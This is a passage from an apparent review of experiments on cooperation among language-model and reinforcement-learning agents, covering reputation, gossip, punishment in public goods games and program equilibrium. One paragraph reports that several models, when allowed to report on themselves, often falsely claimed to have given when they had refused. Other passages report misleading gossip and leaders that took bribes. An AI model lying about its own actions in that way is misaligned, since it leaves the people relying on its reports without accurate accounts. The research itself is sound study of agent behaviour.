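| **Image scoring** | good | bad | 51% |
| **Shunning** | bad | bad | 24% |

Under shunning, a donor paired with a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so bad reputations spread through the population. Stern judging probably does best because agents that help defectors also get a bad reputation, which keeps unconditional givers from taking over.

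### When observers disagree

The ranking changes when observers form their own opinions. Suppose X thinks B is bad, Y thinks B is good, and both watch A refuse to give to B. Under stern judging, X approves of A and Y disapproves. If A had given instead, X would have disapproved and Y approved. Either way, X and Y end up disagreeing about A as well as B.

Suppose two observers start in full agreement and each independently misjudges 1 per cent of acts. Under stern judging, they will disagree about 17 per cent of agents after judging everyone ten times, and about 43 per cent after fifty. In the long run they will disagree about half of the agents, however rare the errors are, for the same reason that two tit-for-tat players end up cooperating only half the time. A donor's opinion of a recipient is then unrelated to how that recipient has treated others, so agents no longer benefit from giving.

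Simple standing spreads disagreement more slowly, because two observers who disagree about a recipient still both approve of giving to them. Image scoring doesn't spread it at all, because it ignores the recipient. Pires and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Llama 3.3 70B, whose judgements of donors roughly matched stern judging, produced the most cooperation when opinions were shared and almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring and produced moderate cooperation in both cases. In their model, sharing opinions reduces disagreement by about 63 per cent if each agent adopts another's opinion once on average.

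Pires and colleagues identified each model's rule by giving 21 models short descriptions of a donor's act and the recipient's reputation, then asking whether the donor was good or bad. Nearly all the models agreed on how to judge donors when the recipient was in good standing. When the recipient was bad, most approved of giving but differed on how to judge a refusal. Within most families, the newer and larger models moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

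A model's rule also depends on the prompt. When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, although other rules produce more cooperation when opinions are shared. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away from image scoring after reading background information, and became more willing to approve of refusing to cooperate with agents that have bad reputations. One version of that information included the statement that defection can be acceptable in certain situations, so it partly supplied the answer.

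### Generations of language-model donors

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop rules of this kind without being given them. They had 12 copies of one model play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units, donors could give any amount, and recipients got twice what the donor gave. Each agent first wrote a one-sentence strategy. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations.

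Donors saw what share of its resources the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier recipient had given before then, and so on for up to three steps. A donor could so tell whether the recipient had refused a generous agent or a stingy one. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to one step, cooperation increased less among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's small gains disappeared. They note that the longer record may have helped just by showing how generous the population was.

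With the full record, only Claude's agents became reliably richer over the generations. Gemini's gained little, and GPT-4o's gave less and less. One of Claude's tenth-generation strategies opened by giving 62 per cent, while one of GPT-4o's opened by giving 6 per cent. Claude's agents succeeded in only three of their five runs. In those three, first-generation donors gave 50 to 54 per cent on average, against 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, which is plausible but hard to establish from five runs.

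Donations may have risen because Claude tended to write a slightly more generous strategy whenever it revised an old one, rather than because the agents rewarded generosity. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. An experimenter could check by choosing the survivors at random. If donations still rose, selection would not be the cause. For this reason, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition without selection, although it studies a market and not the donation game.

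All three models are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers newer models but uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which tests direct reciprocity. In Affonso's tests, cooperation rates changed so much between releases that the 2024 ranking is a poor guide to today's models.

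### Public gossip

Donors in Vallinder and Hughes's game received accurate records from the experimenter. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agents had to supply the information themselves. Nine copies of a model played 36 rounds, and each pair met once. Donating cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5. Only the recipient saw what the donor did, and it then published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read all earlier messages.

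The prompt told agents to maximise their own long-term points and gave a discount factor, the weight of each round's points relative to the round before. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain giving if the game has no known end and the discount factor is at least the cost of giving divided by the benefit, which is 0.2 here. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to give. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which donors gave. In every column but the third, the agents believed the game had no fixed end. The discount factor was 0.99 in every column but the last.

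| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off** | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| **o4-mini** | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
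| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |

Self-interested agents should give only in the second column, and DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini did almost exactly that. GPT-4o Mini almost always gave when there was gossip, whether or not giving benefited it. Gossip therefore raised cooperation in every model, but incentives can't fully explain its effect on GPT-4o Mini.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more responsive to incentives but not less cooperative. The cleanest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which they tested with reasoning on and off. The two versions differed clearly only at the low discount factor, where the version without reasoning still donated in 27 per cent of rounds. Each figure comes from just five games, and some are very uncertain. Qwen's 69 per cent, for example, has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

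The gossip condition also added a sentence to the prompt telling agents that others might act on past messages. This suggests to agents that reputation matters before they have read any gossip. To test this, an experimenter could keep the sentence but shuffle the donors' names in the log. If agents gave just as often, cooperation would not depend on the content of the gossip.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a 0 or 1. When nobody had told the agents what the digits meant, o4-mini's giving fell to 20 per cent and Llama's to 10. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval, o4-mini returned to 99 per cent and Llama to 81. This shows that agents need a shared understanding of the signals. The evidence is much weaker for Zhu and colleagues' claim that digits still can't replace language. They base it on four models that gave less than they had with full messages, but each gap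 is only about one standard error or less, so chance could easily explain it.

### Learning from reward alone

A reinforcement learner has a harder task, because the reward for giving comes later and from someone else. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained a single learner in a population that followed fixed rules similar to simple standing or stern judging. Donors could give any fraction of the full amount, and recipients rated them from 0 to 1.

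The learner used the public record to build a model of how the others rate donors and how they treat an agent with a given rating. It could then predict how a gift to a recipient with a given rating would affect its own reputation, and how much later donors would give it as a result. Suppose a full gift takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3. If the learner gives 0.1 more, it loses 0.1 points. If the next donor would give it 0.05 more in response, it gains 0.15, so it should give more. If only one later donor responds, giving more benefits the learner when that donor's gift rises by more than a third of the learner's own increase, the same ratio as in Nowak and Sigmund's condition.

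The learner reached 99 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark with no reward beyond the game's own points. It learned both whom to give to and how to rate others. Four existing learning methods ended up doing the same thing in every situation whenever the task required them to distinguish between recipients. The result shows that a learner can fit into a working reputation system, but not that such a system would arise among learners.

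*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) used 50 Q-learning agents that all learned at the same time, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority. Everyone saw the same reputations, which were assigned by a fixed rule that could judge acts within a group differently from acts between groups. Each agent credited any gift it received to its own latest act as a donor, which is a cruder method than tracing the chain.

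Smit and Santos first worked out which combinations of rule and behaviour are stable. If the majority always refuses to cooperate, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can still cooperate when the minority always refuses. Some biased rules supported a society in which the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. The average cooperation rate could therefore be high even when a tenth of the population was excluded, so Smit and Santos also reported the worse-off group's payoff as a share of the better-off group's.

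Many rules that sustain fair cooperation in theory failed when agents had to learn to cooperate, even when the benefit was ten times the cost. Stern judging was among the few that worked almost as well with learning agents as in theory. At lower benefits, it too needed some agents to start with the cooperative strategy. Naive learners in the training experiments described earlier had similar trouble starting from scratch. Stern judging's success here also depends on shared reputations, since it does badly when opinions are private.

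### Failures to test for

Agents may spread false gossip by mistake or on purpose. In Zhu and colleagues' games, Qwen3-235B publicly condemned a donor that had given, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised one that had refused. Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that never gave but praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers.

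Letting donors report on themselves did more damage. Giving fell from 94 to 15 per cent for Llama, from 73 to 22 for Kimi and from 69 to 0 for Qwen, and all three often claimed to have given when they had refused. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini stayed honest and kept giving. Zhu and colleagues' proof that honest gossip is stable relies on the recipient gaining nothing by lying, though the recipient gains nothing by being honest either. A stricter test would give recipients a reason to lie, for example by having agents compete for a limited number of donors.

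An agent that can change its name can escape its record. If donors give to newcomers, an agent that refuses to give should take a new name whenever the name costs less than the gift it avoids giving, which is 1 point in the first example. Donors could refuse newcomers, but then honest newcomers would receive nothing. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Vallinder and Hughes used fixed names, so they can't show how language models behave when names can change. An experimenter could sell new names at prices of 0.5 and 2 points, and record how often agents buy them and how donors treat newcomers.

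Errors can also permanently ruin an honest agent's reputation. Under the strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof, agents never again give to anyone reported as a refuser. If 1 per cent of reports are wrong, an agent that always gives has a 63 per cent chance of a permanent bad name after 100 gifts. Vallinder and Hughes's donors, by contrast, saw only the recipient's latest donation, so one generous act could hide a long history of refusals. An experimenter can plant one false report about a reliable agent, then count how many donors refuse to give to it and how many gifts it must make before they stop refusing. Making the same counts for a habitual refuser shows whether donors can tell the two apart.

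A record can also become too long for an agent to use. Vallinder and Hughes kept theirs to three steps partly because the models they tried couldn't use a full history. Zhu and colleagues put every message into the prompt, but their main game produced only 36. For larger populations, they suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. A donor paired with A may then read that A refused B without learning how B had behaved, which it needs to know to judge the refusal. To test for overload, an experimenter can keep the messages about A and B the same, add hundreds about other agents, and see whether the donor's choice changes.

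## Testing punishment in groups

An agent can use reputation to decide not to help a particular stranger, but a member of a public goods game can't withhold its contribution from a free-rider alone. Withholding it also hurts the other members, sometimes badly.

Suppose seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and may put any number into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every token contributed returns about 0.23 to each agent. If all seven contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 tokens instead, each agent's share of the pot falls by about 4.6, leaving the one that kept its tokens 15.4 ahead and the other six 4.6 behind.

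If another member retaliates by withholding its own 20 tokens, the free-rider loses only 4.6. Four of the six other members would have to withhold everything to cancel the free-rider's gain. That would reduce the group's total earnings by 48 tokens a round and leave the two remaining contributors with about 9 tokens each.

### The deterrence sum

Costly punishment lets agents aim at the free-rider alone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the source of these numbers, an agent can pay 1 token to take 3 from another member of its choice. Withholding everything gains

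20 × (1 − 1.6/7) = 15.4 tokens.

Five punishment points take 15 tokens from the free-rider, which still leaves it slightly better off than if it had contributed. Six points take 18 tokens and leave it 2.6 tokens worse off. The six points cost the punishers six tokens, or one each if they split the points equally. This destroys 24 tokens in total, half of what the group would lose if its members retaliated by withholding contributions for one round.

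The number of punishment points needed to make withholding unprofitable depends on the size of the group. In a group of three with the same multiplier, a member gains only 9.3 tokens by withholding, so four points are enough, but only two other members can pay for them.

If every member believes the threat of punishment, nobody has to carry it out and the group loses no tokens. When agents do punish, later contributions have to make up for the tokens destroyed. A contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total and a punishment point removes 4, so each point has to bring in about 6.7 extra tokens of contributions. Six points therefore leave the group better off only if they lead to more than two rounds of full contributions from an agent that would otherwise have given nothing.

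### Who pays for the punishing?

Agents can punish only after the free-rider has kept its tokens, so punishing brings nothing back in that round. If the free-rider starts to contribute in later rounds, every member gains 4.6 tokens a round, whether or not it helped to punish. An agent that paid all six tokens by itself would then recover them within two rounds, but every agent would do better still if the others paid instead. An agent that contributes to the pot but leaves the punishing to others is called a second-order free-rider.

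An agent's incentive to punish depends on how many points the others will assign. If they will assign exactly five, a sixth makes free-riding unprofitable, so an agent with many rounds ahead has a reason to add it, but the token it spends is wasted if the others will assign six anyway. If everyone knows which round is the last, self-interested agents won't punish in it, so cooperation unravels backward from that round, as it does in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

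*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) reviews several ways a group can ensure that punishment is carried out. The group can punish members who fail to punish, but then someone has to punish those who neglect that duty, and so on without end. It can also reward its punishers, let them earn a good reputation, or give the job to a central authority.

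### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* repeats an experiment with human participants that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a language model choose between two groups and contribute to that group's pot. One group allows no sanctions. In the other, members see what everyone contributed and can then pay 1 token either to take 3 from a member or to give a member 1. The agents have a separate budget of 20 tokens for this and keep what they don't spend.

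In the human experiment, people often preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the end 92.9 per cent had moved to the group with them. They contributed 18.3 tokens out of 20 on average, and punished 1.66 times for every reward. The table gives the same figures for the models. Its last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how far actual earnings fell short of what an agent would earn without punishment. That amount is 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed, because rewards only move tokens between members.

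| Model | Contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
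| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, and all of them contributed less than the four conventional ones. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each. (Later tests found conventional models defecting as well, so the split may belong to these snapshots.)

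High contributions didn't guarantee high earnings. GPT-4o-mini contributed slightly more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less a round, because its agents spent so much on punishing each other. In the one run of o3-mini at high effort, agents ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions might have been lower without punishment, and there was no condition in which no agent could use sanctions, so these losses don't prove that punishment was a mistake.

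It's doubtful that the threat of punishment kept Llama contributing. When the researchers weakened punishment so that each token spent took away only one from the target, deterring a free-rider in a group of seven would have required 16 points instead of six. Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens, practically the same as before. It also contributed 18.7 when the multiplier was only 1.2. Each check was a single run, but they suggest that Llama's cooperation came from the model's design rather than from punishment.

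All the models used rewards more than punishments, while people did the opposite. The researchers ask whether the models understand deterrence. The ratio of rewards to punishments isn't enough to answer this, because it also depends on how many free-riders there are to punish. GPT-4o's agents always contributed more than 5 tokens, so they had little reason to punish anyone. An experimenter could find out more by adding a scripted free-rider to a group of GPT-4o agents.

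Rewards also have an advantage in this game, since they destroy nothing. But they take many more tokens than punishment to make contributing worthwhile. Each contributor would need 16 tokens in rewards every round, so seven contributors would need 112 of the group's 140 sanctioning tokens. A threat of punishment would need only six tokens, and the group would spend them only when someone defected.

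Joining the group with sanctions is also not clear evidence that an agent wants enforcement. An alternative version of the prompt told agents that they would receive the extra 20 tokens if they joined that group, which seems to give them a reason to join and then do nothing. The reported earnings are too high for only that group to have received the tokens, so members of both groups must have received them. Experimenters should tell agents that the budget is the same in either group.

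### Punishment that doesn't raise contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared games with and without punishment. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each member. In the punishment version, an agent could then assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. The agents were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

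The table gives average contributions in the final round. A positive targeting slope means that agents who contributed more also received more punishment.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Targeting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3.0 | 15.2 | |
| **Qwen 0.5B** | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| **Qwen 1.5B** | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| **Qwen 3B** | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| **Qwen 7B** | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
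| **Qwen 14B** | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| **Qwen 32B** | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment raised human contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered those of every model. The results differ partly because people had almost stopped contributing by the last round when they couldn't punish, so their contributions had a lot of room to rise, while the models' contributions had never collapsed.

Three of the models mostly punished the agents that contributed most. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, and it also occurs among people, more in some societies than in others. One explanation for it in people is that free-riders take revenge on the cooperators who punished them. Teo therefore checked whether agents that had received more punishment in one round gave more in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12 for every model, so punishment received did not predict punishment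 given. In the 1.5B and 14B models, the antisocial pattern appeared in the first round, when no agent had yet been punished.

Teo cautions that the targeting slopes are unstable, changing direction with model size and moving substantially with the wording. Teo also notes that the program that read the agents' replies counted any reply it couldn't interpret as zero punishment, but considers this a minor problem for the slopes and correlations. However, zeros scattered at random would pull both towards zero, which could hide some retaliation.

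A more serious doubt is whether agents knew when they had been punished. The printed prompt for the punishment decision lists what each member contributed that round but doesn't mention any punishment the agent has received. None of the printed contribution prompts mentions that punishment may follow. If agents saw nothing else, they could not have known that they had been punished, except perhaps from an unexplained drop in earnings, so punishment could hardly have deterred them or led them to take revenge.

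Wording also affected contributions. Teo called the same sanction a deduction, a fee, points or punishment. Harsher words didn't consistently lower contributions, but at 14B the average final-round contribution ranged from 5.9 tokens with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment". That gap is more than twice the fall that Teo attributes to the punishment stage itself.

### Separating deterrence, revenge and misdirected punishment

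An experimenter can test for deterrence by filling the other six places in the seven-agent game with scripted members that contribute everything and punish anyone who gives nothing. In one version they assign three punishment points in total, which leaves a free-rider 6.4 tokens ahead. In the other they assign nine, which leaves it 11.6 behind. The tested agent should know the rule in both versions. If it contributes only in the second, it is responding to the size of the penalty. If it contributes equally in both, it has some other reason, perhaps a dislike of being punished at all or a general habit of contributing.

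A test for revenge needs two scripted members who contribute the same amount, only one of whom punishes the tested agent. The experimenter then compares how many points the agent assigns to each of them in the next round. This works only if agents keep the same labels from round to round and learn who punished them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reshuffled the labels every round, and Teo told agents in their prompts that targets would not know who had punished them, so neither experiment could have detected revenge against a particular punisher.

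Announcing the last round provides another check on why agents punish. Punishment in that round can't influence later contributions, so an agent that still punishes either has another reason or hasn't accounted for the game ending.

The simplest measure of misdirected punishment is the share of points assigned to members who contributed fully. Suppose five agents give the full 20 tokens each, one gives 10 and one gives nothing. If 3 of the 12 punishment points go to the five full contributors, the misdirected share is 25 per cent. Random punishment would have put 71 per cent of points on full contributors, so this group targets its punishment fairly well. The same 25 per cent would be no better than chance in a group where only a quarter of the possible targets were full contributors. If a study reports the share without this baseline, punishers can look less accurate simply because more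 members contribute fully.

### A leader who can fine the others

Appointing one agent to do all the punishing removes the second dilemma if punishing costs that agent nothing. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In groups of five, each agent received 10 points a round for 15 rounds. One agent was the leader throughout and could fine the others within a fixed budget, at no cost to itself. No agent received the points taken as fines.

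Every agent had instructions to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders were also responsible for the group's earnings, and some of these were told to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. The table covers games in which nobody could pay the leader and past choices weren't public. A group would earn 50 points a round if nobody contributed or paid fines, and 125 on average if everyone contributed everything.

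| Model | Leader's goal | Members' contribution | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | own earnings | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | own and group earnings | 5.5 | 84.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | group earnings first | 5.7 | 97.2 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | own earnings | 6.2 | 83.3 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | own and group earnings | 4.8 | 75.1 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | group earnings first | 2.1 | 65.6 |

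In both models, members contributed most under selfish leaders. The size of the fines may explain this. A member gained between 3 and 7 points by withholding 10, depending on the return from the pot, so a fine had to exceed that gain to make withholding unprofitable. In games where members could offer the leader payments, selfish Luna leaders imposed an average fine of 7.7 points on free-riders who offered nothing, which exceeded the gain at every return tested. Luna leaders that put the group first fined them an average of 2.3 points, which was always less than the gain. An agent told to protect the group's earnings may be reluctant to impose fines because they lower those earnings at once and raise contributions only later. Luna groups whose leaders put the group first still earned the most, probably because those leaders contributed more themselves.

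Private payments to the leader undermined the fines. Selfish Luna leaders fined free-riders who offered a payment 1.8 points, compared with 7.7 points for those who didn't, so members lost fewer points by bribing the leader than by contributing. Allowing payments lowered the earnings of these groups by 8.4 per cent when choices were private and by 20.2 per cent when contributions, offers and fines were public. Baltaji and Varshney then added a scripted member that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. With this member present, making the record public cut the other members' contributions under selfish Luna leaders from 6.3 to 3.2 points.

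Claude Haiku 5.5 members hardly ever offered bribes, but selfish leaders raised their fines by about a quarter when payments were possible, while contributions fell by 16 per cent. Fines are a loss to the group when contributions fall alongside them. The experiment can't show whether having a leader who could impose fines was better than having none, because every game included one.

### Learning to punish for a reward

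Reinforcement learners keep punishing only if doing so increases their reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi trained populations of five learners on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a member of another pair (third-party punishment), or both. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target.

The environment also paid a bonus for punishing a defector. When the bonus was 7, a punisher lost 3 points overall, and no population learned to punish or cooperate, even when agents could choose partners by their public reputations. When the bonus was 12, a punisher gained 2 points overall, and every population learned to cooperate. Reputation and partner choice therefore didn't solve the second-order problem for these learners, although they might for agents that plan further ahead.

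Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated most but earned the lowest total reward. Those with only direct punishment cooperated somewhat less and earned the most. With the larger bonus, punishing a defector lowered the population's total reward by a net 1 point, whereas punishing a cooperator lowered it by 13. Direct punishers often punished cooperators early in training but later stopped, while populations with third-party punishment never stopped entirely.

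In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied how agents learn to enforce a rule. Their agents moved around a grid collecting berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous and cut the value of later berries to 1, starting 100 time steps after an agent collected it. The delay made it hard for an agent to learn which berry was to blame.

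In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see. An agent that hit a marked agent with a "punishing beam" gained a net 15 points, while one that hit an unmarked agent lost 20. The target lost 35 points in either case. Other populations had this taboo and a second one, on a harmless berry.

Although the extra taboo was pointless, agents with it learned to punish violations and obey the rules faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice, since more violations give agents more chances to learn how to recognise and hit an offender, and the skill is the same for both rules.

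This is relevant to how agents learn enforcement but has little bearing on social dilemmas, because avoiding poison is in an agent's own interest and berries were plentiful. As in Dasgupta and Musolesi's successful populations, the environment also determined who deserved punishment and rewarded agents for punishing them. Neither experiment shows learners giving up reward to punish others for the sake of the group.

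### Does punishment leave the group better off?

Efficiency is a better measure here, because a rise in contributions doesn't answer this question. It puts a group's earnings, after all punishment costs, on a scale where 0 is what the group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In the seven-agent game, those earnings are 140 and 224 tokens a round.

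Suppose that allowing punishment raises the average contribution from 10 to 14 tokens, and that agents assign 12 punishment points a round. Without punishment, the group earns 182 tokens, an efficiency of 0.50. The higher contributions would raise earnings to 198.8 tokens, but the 12 points destroy 48 tokens, so the group ends with 150.8 and an efficiency of 0.13. Punishment would have increased the group's earnings only if agents had reached the same contributions with four or fewer points a round.

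The best evidence on this balance comes from experiments with people. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 participants and varied 14 features of the game, including group size, length and whether players could chat. They tested each combination of features with and without punishment. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what people had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave with new combinations, efficiency was 0.72 without punishment and 0.68 with it, a difference that could just barely be due to chance.

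The effects varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, punishment cut efficiency by 44 per cent in one setting and raised it by 29 per cent in another. The rise in contributions was modest, equivalent to 1.4 tokens out of 20, so the 12-token gain that Teo used as a human benchmark is far from typical.

Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of punishment's effect, and punishment worked better when they could. Longer games helped only in groups that could communicate. The damage done per coin spent on punishing, which is central to the deterrence calculation, hardly improved the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking may let people agree on what deserves punishment and avoid punishing the same person too much. People, including experts, are poor at guessing how these features combine. None of the 553 people who tried to forecast the second wave,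 53 of them academics, did better than a fairly simple statistical model.

Language models may not benefit from communication the way people do. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, described earlier, one-word messages raised contributions in a game with punishment while payoffs fell. But the models couldn't agree on a rule in a single word, so the experiment is a weak test of the human finding.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested voluntary sanctions in a simulated market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents produced and bartered three goods over 200 rounds, and any of them could accept a partner's goods without delivering its own. The researchers increased the number of scripted cheats as the game went on. Agents could talk in every version, and in one they could also anonymously spend 1 unit of their own earnings to take 3 from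 any agent they chose.

That version came last of the eight tested. Honest agents earned an average of 685 units over the whole run, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk and 1,556 when they could hand a trade to a neutral mediator. Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding. But if agents had only declined to punish, the market should have done about as well as the one with talk alone. It did much worse even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, with 189 units against 318.

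Honest agents may have punished one another, or the threat of anonymous sanctions may have discouraged trade. Ng and Shen's explanation predicts few sanctions and mutual punishment predicts many, so a count of sanctions, with the record of each target, would help to decide between them. The gap would also be easier to interpret if each version had been run more than once.

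## Cooperation between agents that can inspect each other

Retaliation, reputation and punishment all work after an agent has acted. The owners of software agents can also show others the program that will make a decision before it runs. A person can only promise to cooperate, and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that promise doesn't remove the incentive to defect. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that a charity could publish the code that decides where its money goes. Governments do something similar when they publish a constitution, although a constitution can't be run like code to see what it will do.

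### Matching texts

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of a move. Each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player switches to a different program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game has only one round.

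Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1 point, so the result covers some unequal outcomes. For example, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time, which gives the first player 1.8 points and the second 3.8. The first player has no reason to switch, because any other program would earn it at most 1 point. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so inspection, like repetition, makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

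Text matching also breaks easily. If one programmer types an extra space, or writes "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", the two programs defect against each other even though they have the same purpose. Two players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but companies that write large programs separately are unlikely to produce identical ones.

### Cooperating on proof

A program that runs its opponent's code and copies the resulting move fails when its opponent does the same, because each program simulates the other forever and neither outputs a move.

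*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, instead of running that program. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise, so no defector can exploit it, provided that the proof system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots seem to face the same endless circle, since each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, gets them out. It says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

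1. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each then cooperates, which makes P true.
3. The proof system can verify steps 1 and 2 by examining the two programs, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem it can prove P, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. It still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some length, as long as that length is large enough.

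The outcome depends on which action requires the proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also examine a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, although its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof is the same as the one that two FairBots cooperate, with the actions swapped. When the program meets a FairBot with a limit on proof length, it cooperates and FairBot defects. The outcome of that pairing was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system, with a computer-checked proof.

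FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Cooperating by simulation

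Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to running the other program and found a way to stop the endless loop. His program has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

Suppose programs A and B both follow this rule with ε = 0.1. A has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating at once, and otherwise it simulates B. The simulated B follows the same rule, either cooperating at once or simulating A, and so on. The chain averages nine simulations and has about a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching 50. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each program further up the chain, until A itself cooperates. The process resembles tit-for-tat, with the unconditional cooperation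 as the first move.

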